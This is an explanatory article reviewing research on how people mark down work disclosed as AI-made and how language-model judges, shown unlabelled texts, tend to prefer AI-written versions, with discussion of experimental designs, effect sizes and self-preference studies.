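# Human penalties for disclosed AI work and model preferences for AI-written work

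## What exactly do the two findings measure?

People tend to rate work lower once they learn that an AI system made it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, seem to do the opposite. Given an AI-written text and a human-written one, with no author named on either, they choose the AI-written one more often than people do. Both tendencies now occur in the same workplaces, because models do some of the reading and ranking that only people used to do.

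Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm has a model write a market report. The manager thinks the report is solid, but rates it lower after learning that a model wrote it. The firm also uses a screening model to help choose which reports to show a client. The screening model isn't told who wrote each report, and it ranks the analyst's report above one that a colleague wrote without AI.

The manager reacted to learning where the report came from, while the model had only the text. The case therefore doesn't establish that the manager dislikes AI work or that the model likes it. The manager might have kept the original mark without finding out, and the model's ranking might have changed if someone had typed "written by AI" at the top of the file.

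### How a language model acts as a judge

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. By predicting one word after another, it can write an essay, a piece of code, or an evaluation of either. A language model is called a model judge when someone gives it a piece of work to grade, or two pieces and asks which is better.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the procedure into a formula, here with slightly simplified symbols:

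*E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*)

*x* is the work being judged, and *C* is the context, meaning the instruction, the criteria and anything else in the prompt. The sign ⊕ means that the two are combined into a single input. *P* stands for the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations, and *E* is the resulting evaluation, which may be a number, a choice or a written comment. Because the model normally samples its answer from those probabilities, the same judge can answer the same question differently on two runs.

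Most experiments collect either a score or a choice. Gu and colleagues reprint a sample prompt for each. In the scoring prompt, the model gets a news article and a summary of it, and has to rate the summary on four dimensions from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In the choice prompt, it gets the article and two summaries and has to pick the better one, but need not explain why. A scoring prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on using models as judges, has the judge write an explanation before giving a rating out of 10. Some choice prompts allow a tie. When they don't, the judge has to pick a winner even if it has almost no basis for preferring one.

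Developers of AI systems were the first heavy users of model judges. They use them to rank the outputs of other models, fill public leaderboards and supply the feedback that trains new models. Their use has since spread well beyond AI development, including to essay grading, the screening of job applications and code review (Haverals and Martin, 2026, *The Human-Authorship Halo*). Some models evaluate work without ranking it. At AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

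### Changing the label or changing the text

Studies of people mostly hold the text fixed and vary the label, meaning any statement, true or false, about who or what made the work. *Know Your Author* (2026) is an especially clean example. It used two short pieces of fiction written by one AI system and randomly presented them to readers as human-written, as AI-written or with no label. Every reader of a given story saw the same words, so if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

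The label effect is the change in a judge's rating that the label alone causes, with the text held identical. A disclosure penalty is a fall in the rating when the label says that AI made the work or helped to make it. Disclosure ordinarily means a true label that the author or publisher provides. Labelling is broader, because experimenters routinely give some readers false labels, which they must do to present an AI-written story under a human byline.

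The main finding about people measures how they respond to a disclosure that AI was used. Across 16 experiments, readers who learned that AI had written creative work or helped with it rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the Michigan Ross business school's summary of its own professor's research. Manav Raj, who led the experiments, was careful about their scope in an interview with Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The team kept the writing constant and changed only what readers believed about its author, so the results don't show how good AI writing is.

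Studies of models mostly hide the author and vary the text instead, putting an AI-written version next to a human-written one. They measure the text effect, which is the difference in a judge's ratings of AI-written and human-written texts when no author is named. In the main finding, from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models on average chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did.

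A text effect is harder to interpret than a label effect. Two texts on the same subject can differ in length, polish, detail and accuracy, so a judge who favours the AI-written one may be right. Laurito and colleagues therefore also asked people to choose without knowing which text was AI-written. If people pick the AI-written version as often as the model does, better writing could explain the model's choices. If the model picks it much more often, the researchers interpret the difference as bias. That interpretation assumes that people's choices are a fair measure of quality, which is doubtful if hurried readers miss things a model would catch.

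In the formula for a model judge, a label experiment changes *C* and holds *x* fixed, while a text experiment does the reverse. Either experiment can use human or model judges, so there are four separate questions.

| Who judges | Same text, different labels | Different texts, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do readers rate a text lower when they hear that AI wrote it? | Do readers who know nothing about the authors prefer the AI-written text or the human-written one? |
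| Models | Does a model rate a text lower when the prompt says that AI wrote it? | Does a model with no information about the authors prefer the AI-written text or the human-written one? |

The finding about people measures how their ratings change when work is labeled as AI-written, while the finding about models measures whether they pick AI-written text over human-written text when neither is labeled. The two findings can't contradict each other, because they differ in both who is judging and what the experimenter changed. The same judge, whether a person or a model, might prefer the AI-written version in a blind test and still mark it down when it's labeled.

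### Blind, open-label and swapped-label tests

One experiment can measure both effects if it runs the same pairs of texts under three conditions. The judge sees no author names in the blind condition and the true names in the open-label condition. In the swapped-label condition, the AI-written text carries the human's name and the human-written text carries the AI's. Haverals and Martin, who call this last condition "counterfactual", tested both people and models under all three. Each pair matched a passage from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine styles, with a version by GPT-4. Each human participant saw only one condition, because anyone who saw the labels change would have guessed the point of the test.

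A little arithmetic shows how the conditions fit together. Let *t* be the text effect, counted as the number of percentage points by which the AI-written text beats an even split when nobody is named. Let *l* be the number of points that true labels cost it. If false labels help the AI-written text exactly as much as true ones hurt it, the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the AI-written text is:

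- blind: 50 + *t*
- open-label: 50 + *t* − *l*
- swapped-label: 50 + *t* + *l*

If the shares were, for example, 60% blind, 48% with open labels and 72% with swapped labels, the text effect would be 10 points and the label effect *l* would be 12. Haverals and Martin report the gap between the swapped-label and open-label shares, which they call attribution bias. Here it would be 24 points, twice *l*, because swapping the labels both removes the AI label from the AI-written text and gives it the human one. With real judges, a true label may lower the share more than a false one raises it, and then the blind share won't be halfway between the other two.

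A firm that wants to know how its screening model will treat openly disclosed AI work needs 50 + *t* − *l*, with both quantities measured on that model. The blind studies measure *t* for models, but the label studies measure *l* only for people. If the model's text effect is 10 points and its label effect is 3, disclosed AI work wins 57% of its pairs. If the label effect is 12, it wins 48%. Blind tests can't rule out either case, or a negative *l*, which would mean that the model rewards the label.

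Researchers have to show models the labels, and the wording is itself a variable. A label might say "AI wrote this" or "You wrote this". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests the second kind by telling model judges that a piece of work is their own or someone else's, whatever its real source. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) compares a neutral label with labels that name the judge's own model family, a rival company's model or a person. These designs differ from tests of self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), for instance, has a model evaluate résumés that it wrote against human-written ones. A judge could favour its own prose in such a test without seeing any label.

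Participants in a blind test may still suspect that a machine wrote the text, and the measured text effect then includes some of their feelings about AI. Readers of online book reviews and listings often form a view about whether AI wrote a book without seeing a label, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies how that suspicion appears in marketplace reviews. A model might recognise machine prose too, but Laurito and colleagues neither assume nor test this.

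### Reading the numbers

Researchers report these effects in units that don't convert neatly into one another.

The simplest unit is points on a rating scale. If readers rate a story 5.0 on a 1-to-7 scale under a human byline and 4.7 under an AI one, the label effect is −0.3 points. Percentages can be ambiguous, because the same 0.3 points is 6% of the original rating but 5% of the scale's 6-point range.

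To compare results from a 5-point scale with results from a 10-point one, researchers divide the difference between the two averages in each study by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. The result is a standardised difference, usually Cohen's *d*. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 0.3 points above become a *d* of 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small difference can still produce a large *d* if the ratings vary little. For example, a model judge that scores nearly everything between 8 and 9 has a small standard deviation, so a shift of a third of a point can count as a large effect even though no author would notice it.

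Choice experiments report the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the AI-written text. A result of 50% means no preference only if the judge must choose. If people may answer "no preference" and the analyst keeps those answers in the total, the AI-written share can fall below 50% without anyone favouring the human-written text. Cohen's *h* standardises the gap between two such percentages and equals 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂. The invented 72% and 48% give an *h* of about 0.5, and the rule of thumb for interpreting *h* is the same as for *d*.

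A percentage of pairs measures how often a judge prefers something, not how much. A judge that always rates one text 9.4 and the other 9.3 will, if consistent, pick the same winner in 100% of pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found something close to this in practice. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each, and also scored every answer separately. The average scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers on purpose, so less even pairs would probably give steadier verdicts. Still, a single run of a single judge on a close pair is weak evidence.

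The order of the texts can also distort a percentage. Many model judges tend to pick whichever text they read first, so experimenters show each pair in both orders. This keeps the habit from creating a false preference, but it can make a real one look weaker. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the AI-written item nine times out of ten. With both orders shown, half of the habitual choices go to the AI-written item, which adds 40 points to its share, and the remaining choices add 18. The published figure would be 58%, even though the model favours AI-written text 90% of the time when its choice depends on the text.

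## How much do people mark work down when told AI made it?

The most thorough answer comes from the 16 creative writing experiments that found the average fall of 6.2%. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran them with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, and reported them in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They preregistered all of them, filing their plans before collecting the data. Readers who believed that AI had written a poem or story rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than readers who believed a person had. That's a small effect by the usual rule of thumb, but nothing the researchers tried reliably removed it.

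### The sixteen experiments

The 16 experiments used nearly the same procedure. US participants recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey site, read one short text and rated it. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model" had written the text, and told others that a person had. In the early experiments, participants rated creativity, quality and enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of the later ones measured the text's appeal. ChatGPT had actually written the texts in 15 of the 16 experiments.

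In one experiment, 2,753 people read stories that researchers had produced with GPT-4. For third-person stories, the AI label lowered the average rating for creativity from 4.92 to 4.72, for quality from 5.42 to 5.21, and for enjoyment from 5.01 to 4.77. Most readers who saw the label still thought the stories were fairly good.

*The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary of the research, reports a pooled Cohen's *d* of 0.24 and a statistically significant penalty in 14 of 16 experiments.

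If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.24 means that a text that would rank exactly in the middle under a human label ranks at about the 41st percentile under an AI label. The difference is larger when only the highest-rated texts are selected. If an editor sets a bar that 10% of human-labelled texts clear, about 6.4% would clear it with an AI label. A label that lowers the average rating by a few tenths of a point would therefore reduce the number of AI-labelled texts on the shortlist by more than a third.

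Raj and colleagues compared ratings of work labeled as AI-made with ratings of work labeled as human-made. They call the second group "blind", but its members were told the author was "a poet" in the first experiment and usually "a participant in a prior study" after that. The 6.2% could therefore include some credit for human authorship as well as a deduction for AI. But an anonymous study participant has little prestige, and the gap might be wider if the human label named an author whom readers admire.

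### AI help cost as much as AI authorship

Two of the last experiments added a third label, which attributed the text to a participant using an AI model. When 665 people rated ChatGPT's stories, this label lowered their appeal slightly more than the plain AI label did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

That result might have arisen because ChatGPT's stories were weak. The researchers repeated the experiment with five stories that had won the *Writer's Digest* short story competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably written without AI. Among 1,572 readers, the label "written by AI" lowered the winning stories' ratings by 0.393 points, and "written by a person using AI" lowered them by 0.390.

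So a writer who discloses some AI help can apparently expect to be marked down as much as one who discloses that AI did everything. But the label for partial help didn't show how much the AI had contributed. "A participant in a prior study using an AI model" could describe someone who used the model to fix a few commas, or someone who typed one line and pasted in the answer. If most readers assumed the latter, the experiment compared two labels that meant nearly the same thing to them.

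### What the researchers tried

Raj and colleagues expected readers to mind AI authorship more when a text seemed more human, so they began by comparing first-person with third-person narration, poems with prose, and emotional with neutral subjects. None of these made a consistent difference.

They also changed the characters. In an experiment with 2,739 people, stories about aliens received a smaller penalty on creativity and enjoyment than stories about humans. This fit the theory, but the difference disappeared in a repeat with 3,510 people. In the repeat, stories about animals received a larger penalty on creativity and quality, which the theory doesn't predict. With this many comparisons, a few such results will turn up by chance.

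The researchers next asked some of 3,590 participants to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty for disclosed AI writing was about the same in both groups.

*The authenticity penalty* also tested whether improving AI's reputation would reduce the penalty. Some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI systems. The articles changed their opinion of what AI can do, but they didn't reduce the penalty.

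Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in an experiment with 864 people. Two repeats, each with just over 900 people, found no such effect, even though the second described the AI in still more human language. The AI label made readers like the text less, but it didn't give them mixed feelings, in the sense of stronger positive and negative reactions at once.

These failures are informative because the samples were large and the team repeated the experiments with the most promising results. They don't rule out every way of shrinking the penalty, though. Every participant was paid a small amount to read a short text by a stranger and had no use for it afterwards. Nobody tested a novelist's regular readers, or a manager who needs the report.

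### Is authenticity the reason?

Raj and colleagues favour the explanation that people find AI writing less authentic. They tested it with a mediation analysis, which splits the AI label's effect on how much people like a text into a part that runs through perceived authenticity and a part that doesn't. They estimated how much the label lowers authenticity ratings, and how strongly authenticity is associated with liking the text among people who saw the same label. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part that runs through authenticity.

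*The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327 across the eight experiments in its pooled analysis. Authenticity mediated −0.292 of this, and the remaining −0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero. If these estimates are taken at face value, authenticity accounts for almost nine-tenths of the penalty.

The finding about authenticity probably warrants some caution, because the researchers randomized the labels but not how authentic the stories felt to readers. Someone who enjoys a story less, for whatever reason, may also call it less authentic, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the lower enjoyment to authenticity.

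Readers may mark AI work down partly because they think nobody worked hard on it. In the experiment with GPT-4's stories, the AI label lowered ratings on every measure that might explain the penalty, including how human, moving and meaningful the story seemed. Controlling for any one of those three ratings made the label effect disappear. Perceived effort fell the most, by 1.23 points. Among readers who credited the story with equal effort, those who saw the AI label rated it higher, by about 0.36 points for creativity.

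Perceived authenticity is still the best-supported explanation. It accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, and it remained linked to the ratings when the researchers controlled for all the other candidate explanations. They also ruled out the popular explanation that readers feel AI threatens their identity as humans, which they tested in two experiments. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how authentic a text seems without changing its label.

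### News, pictures and slogans

Other fields mostly show a penalty too. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies of news. An AI label made both the article and its source seem slightly less credible. The penalty was larger when a person had actually written the article, but it didn't depend significantly on how value-laden the topic was.

That last finding is bad for human journalists, because a false AI label does more damage than a true one. This may be because readers already find AI-written articles a little dull under a human byline, so the label lowers their opinion less, but this is a guess.

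*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) sorts the evidence by type of reaction. The AI label had a small negative effect on feelings, such as beauty, awe and liking, and a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning, such as how profound the work is and how much skill it took. It also had a small effect on how people saw colour and shape, although only six studies measured that. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) gives a total of 191 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, but the three groups in de Rooij's abstract add up to 159.

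The results varied a lot between studies, and the penalty was larger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a tool or material. De Rooij told Dolan that this framing may provoke a stronger reaction than people would have in real life.

The most recent experiment, *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), also had the most representative participants. It used national survey panels with 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Everyone rated the same three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Half believed a marketing professional had written them, and half believed AI-powered marketing software had. The AI label lowered ratings by about 0.09 points on a 5-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than half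 the penalty on creative writing.

| Work | Evidence | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poems and stories (Raj and colleagues) | 16 experiments, 27,491 people | *d* = 0.24 |
| News (Kim and colleagues) | 31 studies, 41 effect sizes | Small, for article and source |
| Visual art (de Rooij) | 191 effect sizes | Moderate for meaning, small for feelings and visual features |
| Campaign slogans (Nikolova and colleagues) | 3,628 people in two countries | 0.11 standard deviations |

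The rows aren't strictly comparable. A reader can find a news article less credible without thinking it badly written, and some of the art experiments compared the AI label with no label. Still, in all four bodies of evidence, people rate work lower when told AI made it, and the penalties are small except in judgments of what an artwork means.

### The penalty on the person

Participants in the slogan experiment also said how much they trusted the author to write a creative or persuasive slogan. Trust was about 0.37 standard deviations lower for the AI software than for the marketing professional, more than three times the gap in the ratings of the slogans themselves.

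In most workplaces, the author is a person who used AI rather than the AI itself. Nikolova and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found in thirteen experiments that people trust someone less if that person discloses using AI than if they say nothing. Schilke and Reimann argue that using AI makes the person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with what people expect of someone in that role.

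Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but they still trusted the discloser less. It was larger when a third party exposed the AI use. Employees who use AI are therefore trusted most if nobody finds out, less if they disclose it, and least if someone else reveals it, which gives them an incentive to keep quiet.

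Institutions may fare differently. *The Disclosure Dilemma* describes an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When the institution disclosed at the start that AI had written a message, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution's credibility held up. When readers learned about the AI use only afterwards, they trusted the institution substantially less.

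In that experiment, disclosure lowered people's opinion of the work but not of the institution that made it, while Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure hurt the maker. An institution's reputation presumably depends on much more than one leaflet, whereas participants in an experiment often know nothing about an imaginary colleague except that they used AI. That would explain the difference, but nobody has tested institutions and colleagues side by side.

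### Experiments with no penalty, or the opposite

In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) had 1,383 people read a factual or fictional ChatGPT story about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. They initially found no penalty, as the AI label made no significant difference to creativity, quality or enjoyment for either factual or fictional stories. A second experiment, with poems, did find a penalty, with *d* between about 0.14 and 0.18. Raj, Berg and Seamans concluded at the time that people were generally open to AI content and objected mainly when it imitated human experience.

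The poetry experiment became the first of the 16. Raj and colleagues treated the story experiment as a pilot and left it out of the pooled result because half of its texts were non-fiction. They report that including it gives a similar answer. But the fictional stories showed no penalty either, so the overall record is a little more mixed than 14 out of 16 suggests.

Disclosure also had no overall effect in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), where participants saw example ideas, some from AI, and then came up with their own. When the task was difficult, they were more likely to adopt ideas they knew came from AI. However, they weren't grading anyone's work, and people can adopt a useful idea without thinking highly of its source.

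The Debrief reports on an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about science and health. A notice that AI had generated the post made true posts less credible but often made false ones more credible. If the result holds up, a label meant to make readers cautious could help misinformation. The notice was worded as if a detection system had flagged the post, so the result may not apply when authors disclose AI use themselves.

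An AI label can lower people's ratings of a text without changing their behavior. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) in which 654 people read the same GPT-4 story, labeled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much for the ending as those who saw the human label. In one of the 16 experiments on creative writing, the label also had no significant effect on whether people would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text.

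In *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts whether AI or a person had written them. The increase disappeared once readers learned that AI was involved, even when AI had only edited a human's letter. In the slogan experiment, people who saw the AI label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, though this effect appeared mainly in the Netherlands.

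AI involvement plausibly matters more when people give to charity than when they pay to find out how a story ends. Giving depends on believing that the person asking is sincere, whereas a reader who pays for an ending is buying something for themselves. That fits the authenticity explanation, but two or three experiments on such different behaviours are weak evidence for it.

### Why the results disagree

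Some of the disagreement is probably noise. If the true penalty is 0.11 standard deviations, as for the slogans, an experiment with 654 people split evenly between two labels would detect it only about 30% of the time. In the slogan experiment, the estimated penalty on persuasiveness was 0.088 points in both the US sample and the combined sample, but it was not statistically significant in the US sample alone. Someone who looked only at the US data might have reported that the label had no effect.

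Chance can't explain all the differences in the penalty, and the type of work may explain some of them. De Rooij's results for art suggest that creative work is marked down more when people judge its meaning. But readers also marked down news articles, health messages and fundraising letters when they learned that AI was involved, and *Penalizing Transparency? (2025)* found a penalty for a news article as well. Asking readers to judge a story on objective grounds made no difference. The distinction between creative and factual work therefore explains less than one would expect.

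The evidence conflicts on whether more AI involvement brings a larger penalty. Stories and fundraising letters did equally badly whether AI had written them or only helped. But Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

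One possible explanation comes from Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people doubt headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assume AI wrote them entirely, without human supervision. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* relays the resulting advice to explain what such a label means so that readers don't make false assumptions. If so, a disclosure that clearly limits the AI's role should lead to a smaller penalty than a vague one. The fundraising letters are some evidence against this, since they lost their effect even though the AI's role was limited to editing.

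Whether people are rating the work or its maker seems to matter at least as much. The slogans gave the cleanest comparison, because the same people rated both the work and their trust in its author, and the gap in trust was over three times the gap in ratings. Two experiments could therefore lead to very different conclusions about the "AI penalty" only because participants judged the work in one and the author in the other. A manager may use the first kind of judgment to decide what to do with a report and the second to decide who gets the next assignment.

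### Is the penalty fading?

There's no good evidence that the penalty for disclosed AI work is growing. Raj and colleagues found a penalty throughout their 15 months of research. The estimates from the earliest experiments were fairly small and the one for the prize-winning stories was larger, but the texts, the supposed human authors and the rating questions also changed between experiments, so the difference doesn't show growth.

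The full set of 16 experiments showed no consistent difference in the penalty by familiarity with AI or by demographic group. In the poetry experiment, people who knew ChatGPT and similar tools well seemed to mark first-person poems down less, though the pattern was weak. Based on that pattern, Raj and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the penalty might fade as more people got used to these tools.

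The best case for a decline in the bias comes from visual art, where de Rooij found that it was weaker among younger people and read this as a sign of a generational shift. De Rooij compares the reaction to AI art with early hostility to photography, which eventually became an accepted art form. But a difference between young and old people at one time can't show how either group will feel later, and today's young people may become more biased as they age.

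The small penalty on slogans doesn't show a decline over time either. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the researchers collected the answers between February and April 2025, and slogans are a different kind of work from stories. Measuring a trend would require showing the same texts with the same labels to similar groups of people year after year, and none of these datasets was collected that way. AI systems have improved a lot since most of the participants gave their ratings, so the figures better describe how people reacted to the AI of 2023 to early 2025 than how they react to AI now.

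## Whose work do people and models choose when the author is hidden?

When the author is hidden, people often choose the AI-written text, and in many experiments that compare people with models, models choose it even more often. The best-known evidence comes from Laurito and colleagues, who gave models the sort of choice that a shopping or research assistant might face.

### Products, papers and films

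They collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five models then each wrote a competing text for every item: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, which anyone can download.

The researchers tried to give the models the facts without the human wording. For a product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For a paper, the researchers gave the model everything except the abstract. They also set a word limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the originals. For a film, they gave it only the title and year, so it had to write the plot summary from memory. The film summaries may therefore differ from the human ones in facts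 as well as style.

The same five models chose between the two texts in each pair. They were prompted to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy, although both texts described the same item. Each model answered in its own words, and a second query was used to identify which text it had picked. Answers with no clear pick didn't count. Each model was given every pair twice, once in each order.

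Laurito and colleagues then hired 13 human research assistants to make the same choices, with six judging each type of item. The assistants weren't told who had written each text, and the AI-written texts they saw came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
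|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people and models is widest for products. People usually preferred the human description, while the models chose GPT-4's almost nine times in ten. For papers and films, both leaned towards GPT-4's text, the models more strongly. Products may therefore be the only category where people prefer human writing and models prefer AI writing. For GPT-3.5's film summaries there was no gap.

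People and models both chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's for all three types of item, though the difference was one point when people judged films. The models were therefore responding to more than the fact that a machine had written the text.

### Why only the gap counts as bias

Laurito and colleagues treat people's choices as an upper limit on how much of the models' preference good writing could explain. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time and models chose them 78%, so the researchers count only the 17-point difference as bias.

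People's choices are a fairly reliable measure of quality for a household product, but less so for an abstract in an unfamiliar field, where the model may judge quality better than they do.

The researchers also argue, without relying on the assistants, that because the two texts describe the same product, a judge who treats smoother writing as evidence of a better product is making a mistake. This is persuasive for products, where the AI worked from the features in the human description, but weaker for papers, because a clear abstract is at least some evidence of a clear paper.

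Six people per type of item is also very few. Suppose they all judged the same number of pairs. If one of them had chosen the AI text 90% of the time instead of 30%, the group's average would have risen by 10 points. One person's taste could therefore explain much of the 12-point gap for GPT-4's film summaries. It couldn't explain the 53-point gap for products, because one person switching from never choosing the AI text to always choosing it would move the average by only 17 points.

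The product result is therefore good evidence that these models choose differently from these people. But the human assistants came from an online job board and weren't spending their own money or writing a literature review. They could also say they had no preference, while the models had to recommend something. Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary and ask for a larger one.

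### The exchange with Yu

Two months later, the same journal published a critical letter and a reply. In the letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) praised the experiments but questioned what they mean. Yu noted that nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they may have been reacting to surface features of AI prose rather than to AI authorship. The human texts may also have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, so part of the "bias" might be a correct response to better writing. If developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for effective communication might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

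Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically write the product descriptions and abstracts, two of the three kinds of text. Online sellers often hire professionals to describe their products, and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. Volunteers write the third kind, Wikipedia's plot summaries, but many other sites reuse them.

On efficiency, they asked in effect who the communication is meant to be effective for. If it's meant for people, people's choices are the test, and the models' choices differ from them. If it's meant for AI systems, AI writers have an advantage over human ones, which is the danger the experiments were meant to investigate.

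The researchers largely concede that the models might be responding to an "AI style" rather than to the author's identity, with a halo effect that makes a product seem better because of how its description is written. They maintain that this is still an error and that it harms human sellers just as much.

The reply is convincing on efficiency but less so on polish. Sellers may often hire professionals, but that doesn't show how good these 109 descriptions were. Yu's proposal to add texts written by human experts and control for prose quality would still be the better test.

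Whether the models react to style or to authorship matters mostly for the remedy. If they react to style, a human seller can avoid the disadvantage by having a model rewrite the description. Laurito and colleagues see this as a kind of tax, because people would have to pay for a good model to compete on equal terms.

### Their own writing, or AI writing in general?

One possible explanation is self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models favour summaries they wrote themselves, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own output. If self-preference explained the results for products, papers and films, models such as GPT-4 and Qwen would each favour their own text, and a seller would need to know which model the buyer was using.

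Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to check. Because the same five models did the writing and the choosing, the results for each type of item form a grid of five rows and five columns. Żatuchin fitted this equation to each grid:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human one, and *μ* is the overall level. *a*ᵢ is the general appeal of model *i*'s writing, and *b*ⱼ is model *j*'s general preference for AI text. *γ* applies only when *i* and *j* are the same model, so it measures any extra preference a model has for its own writing. *e*ᵢⱼ is noise.

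In a complete grid, *γ* is the average of the five cells where a model judged its own text minus the average of the other twenty. It was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, or 1.9 overall. Żatuchin then recalculated the overall figure for each of the 120 ways to match the five writers with the five judges as "self". Seventeen gave a figure of at least 1.9, so chance could easily have produced it.

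The data would almost certainly have revealed an own-model preference of 5 points, but they can't rule out one of 2 or 3. Either would be much smaller than the preference all five models shared for GPT-4's product descriptions, which they chose between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public data.

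The reanalysis also suggests that the published percentages understate some models' preferences. In the 27 runs that recorded which text came first, the order of the texts decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. In an extreme case, Llama chose by position for 72% of products when judging its own product descriptions. It picked its own text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders.

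Other research on self-preference has produced mixed results. According to Żatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on equally good texts and found that eight favoured their own writing and nine disfavoured it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong judges' preference for their own answers to checkable problems is mostly justified, because those answers are right. In another study, self-preference disappeared on most criteria once the researchers controlled for quality and the judge's severity.

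Some recent models seem to favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and models compared anonymous answers from AI systems. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings had a negative average correlation with the specialists'. But every answer came from an AI, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would rate answers written by people.

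### People often choose AI writing too

In two 2024 experiments, ChatGPT 3.5 imitated ten well-known poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath. The researchers kept the first five poems it wrote in each style, without picking the best. When 1,634 people tried to tell the imitations from the real poems, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Another 696 people rated ten of the poems on a 7-point scale. One group was told that a person had written all ten, a second was told that AI had, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. Across the three groups, the AI poems scored about 1.05 points higher for overall quality (*d* = 0.67), and each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five human ones. But readers who were told that AI had written the poems rated them 0.81 points lower than readers who were told a person had.

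These readers gave poems lower ratings when they were labeled as AI-written, but gave higher ratings to the poems AI had actually written. If the two effects are additive, a correctly labeled AI poem would still be rated about 0.2 points higher than a correctly labeled poem by a famous poet.

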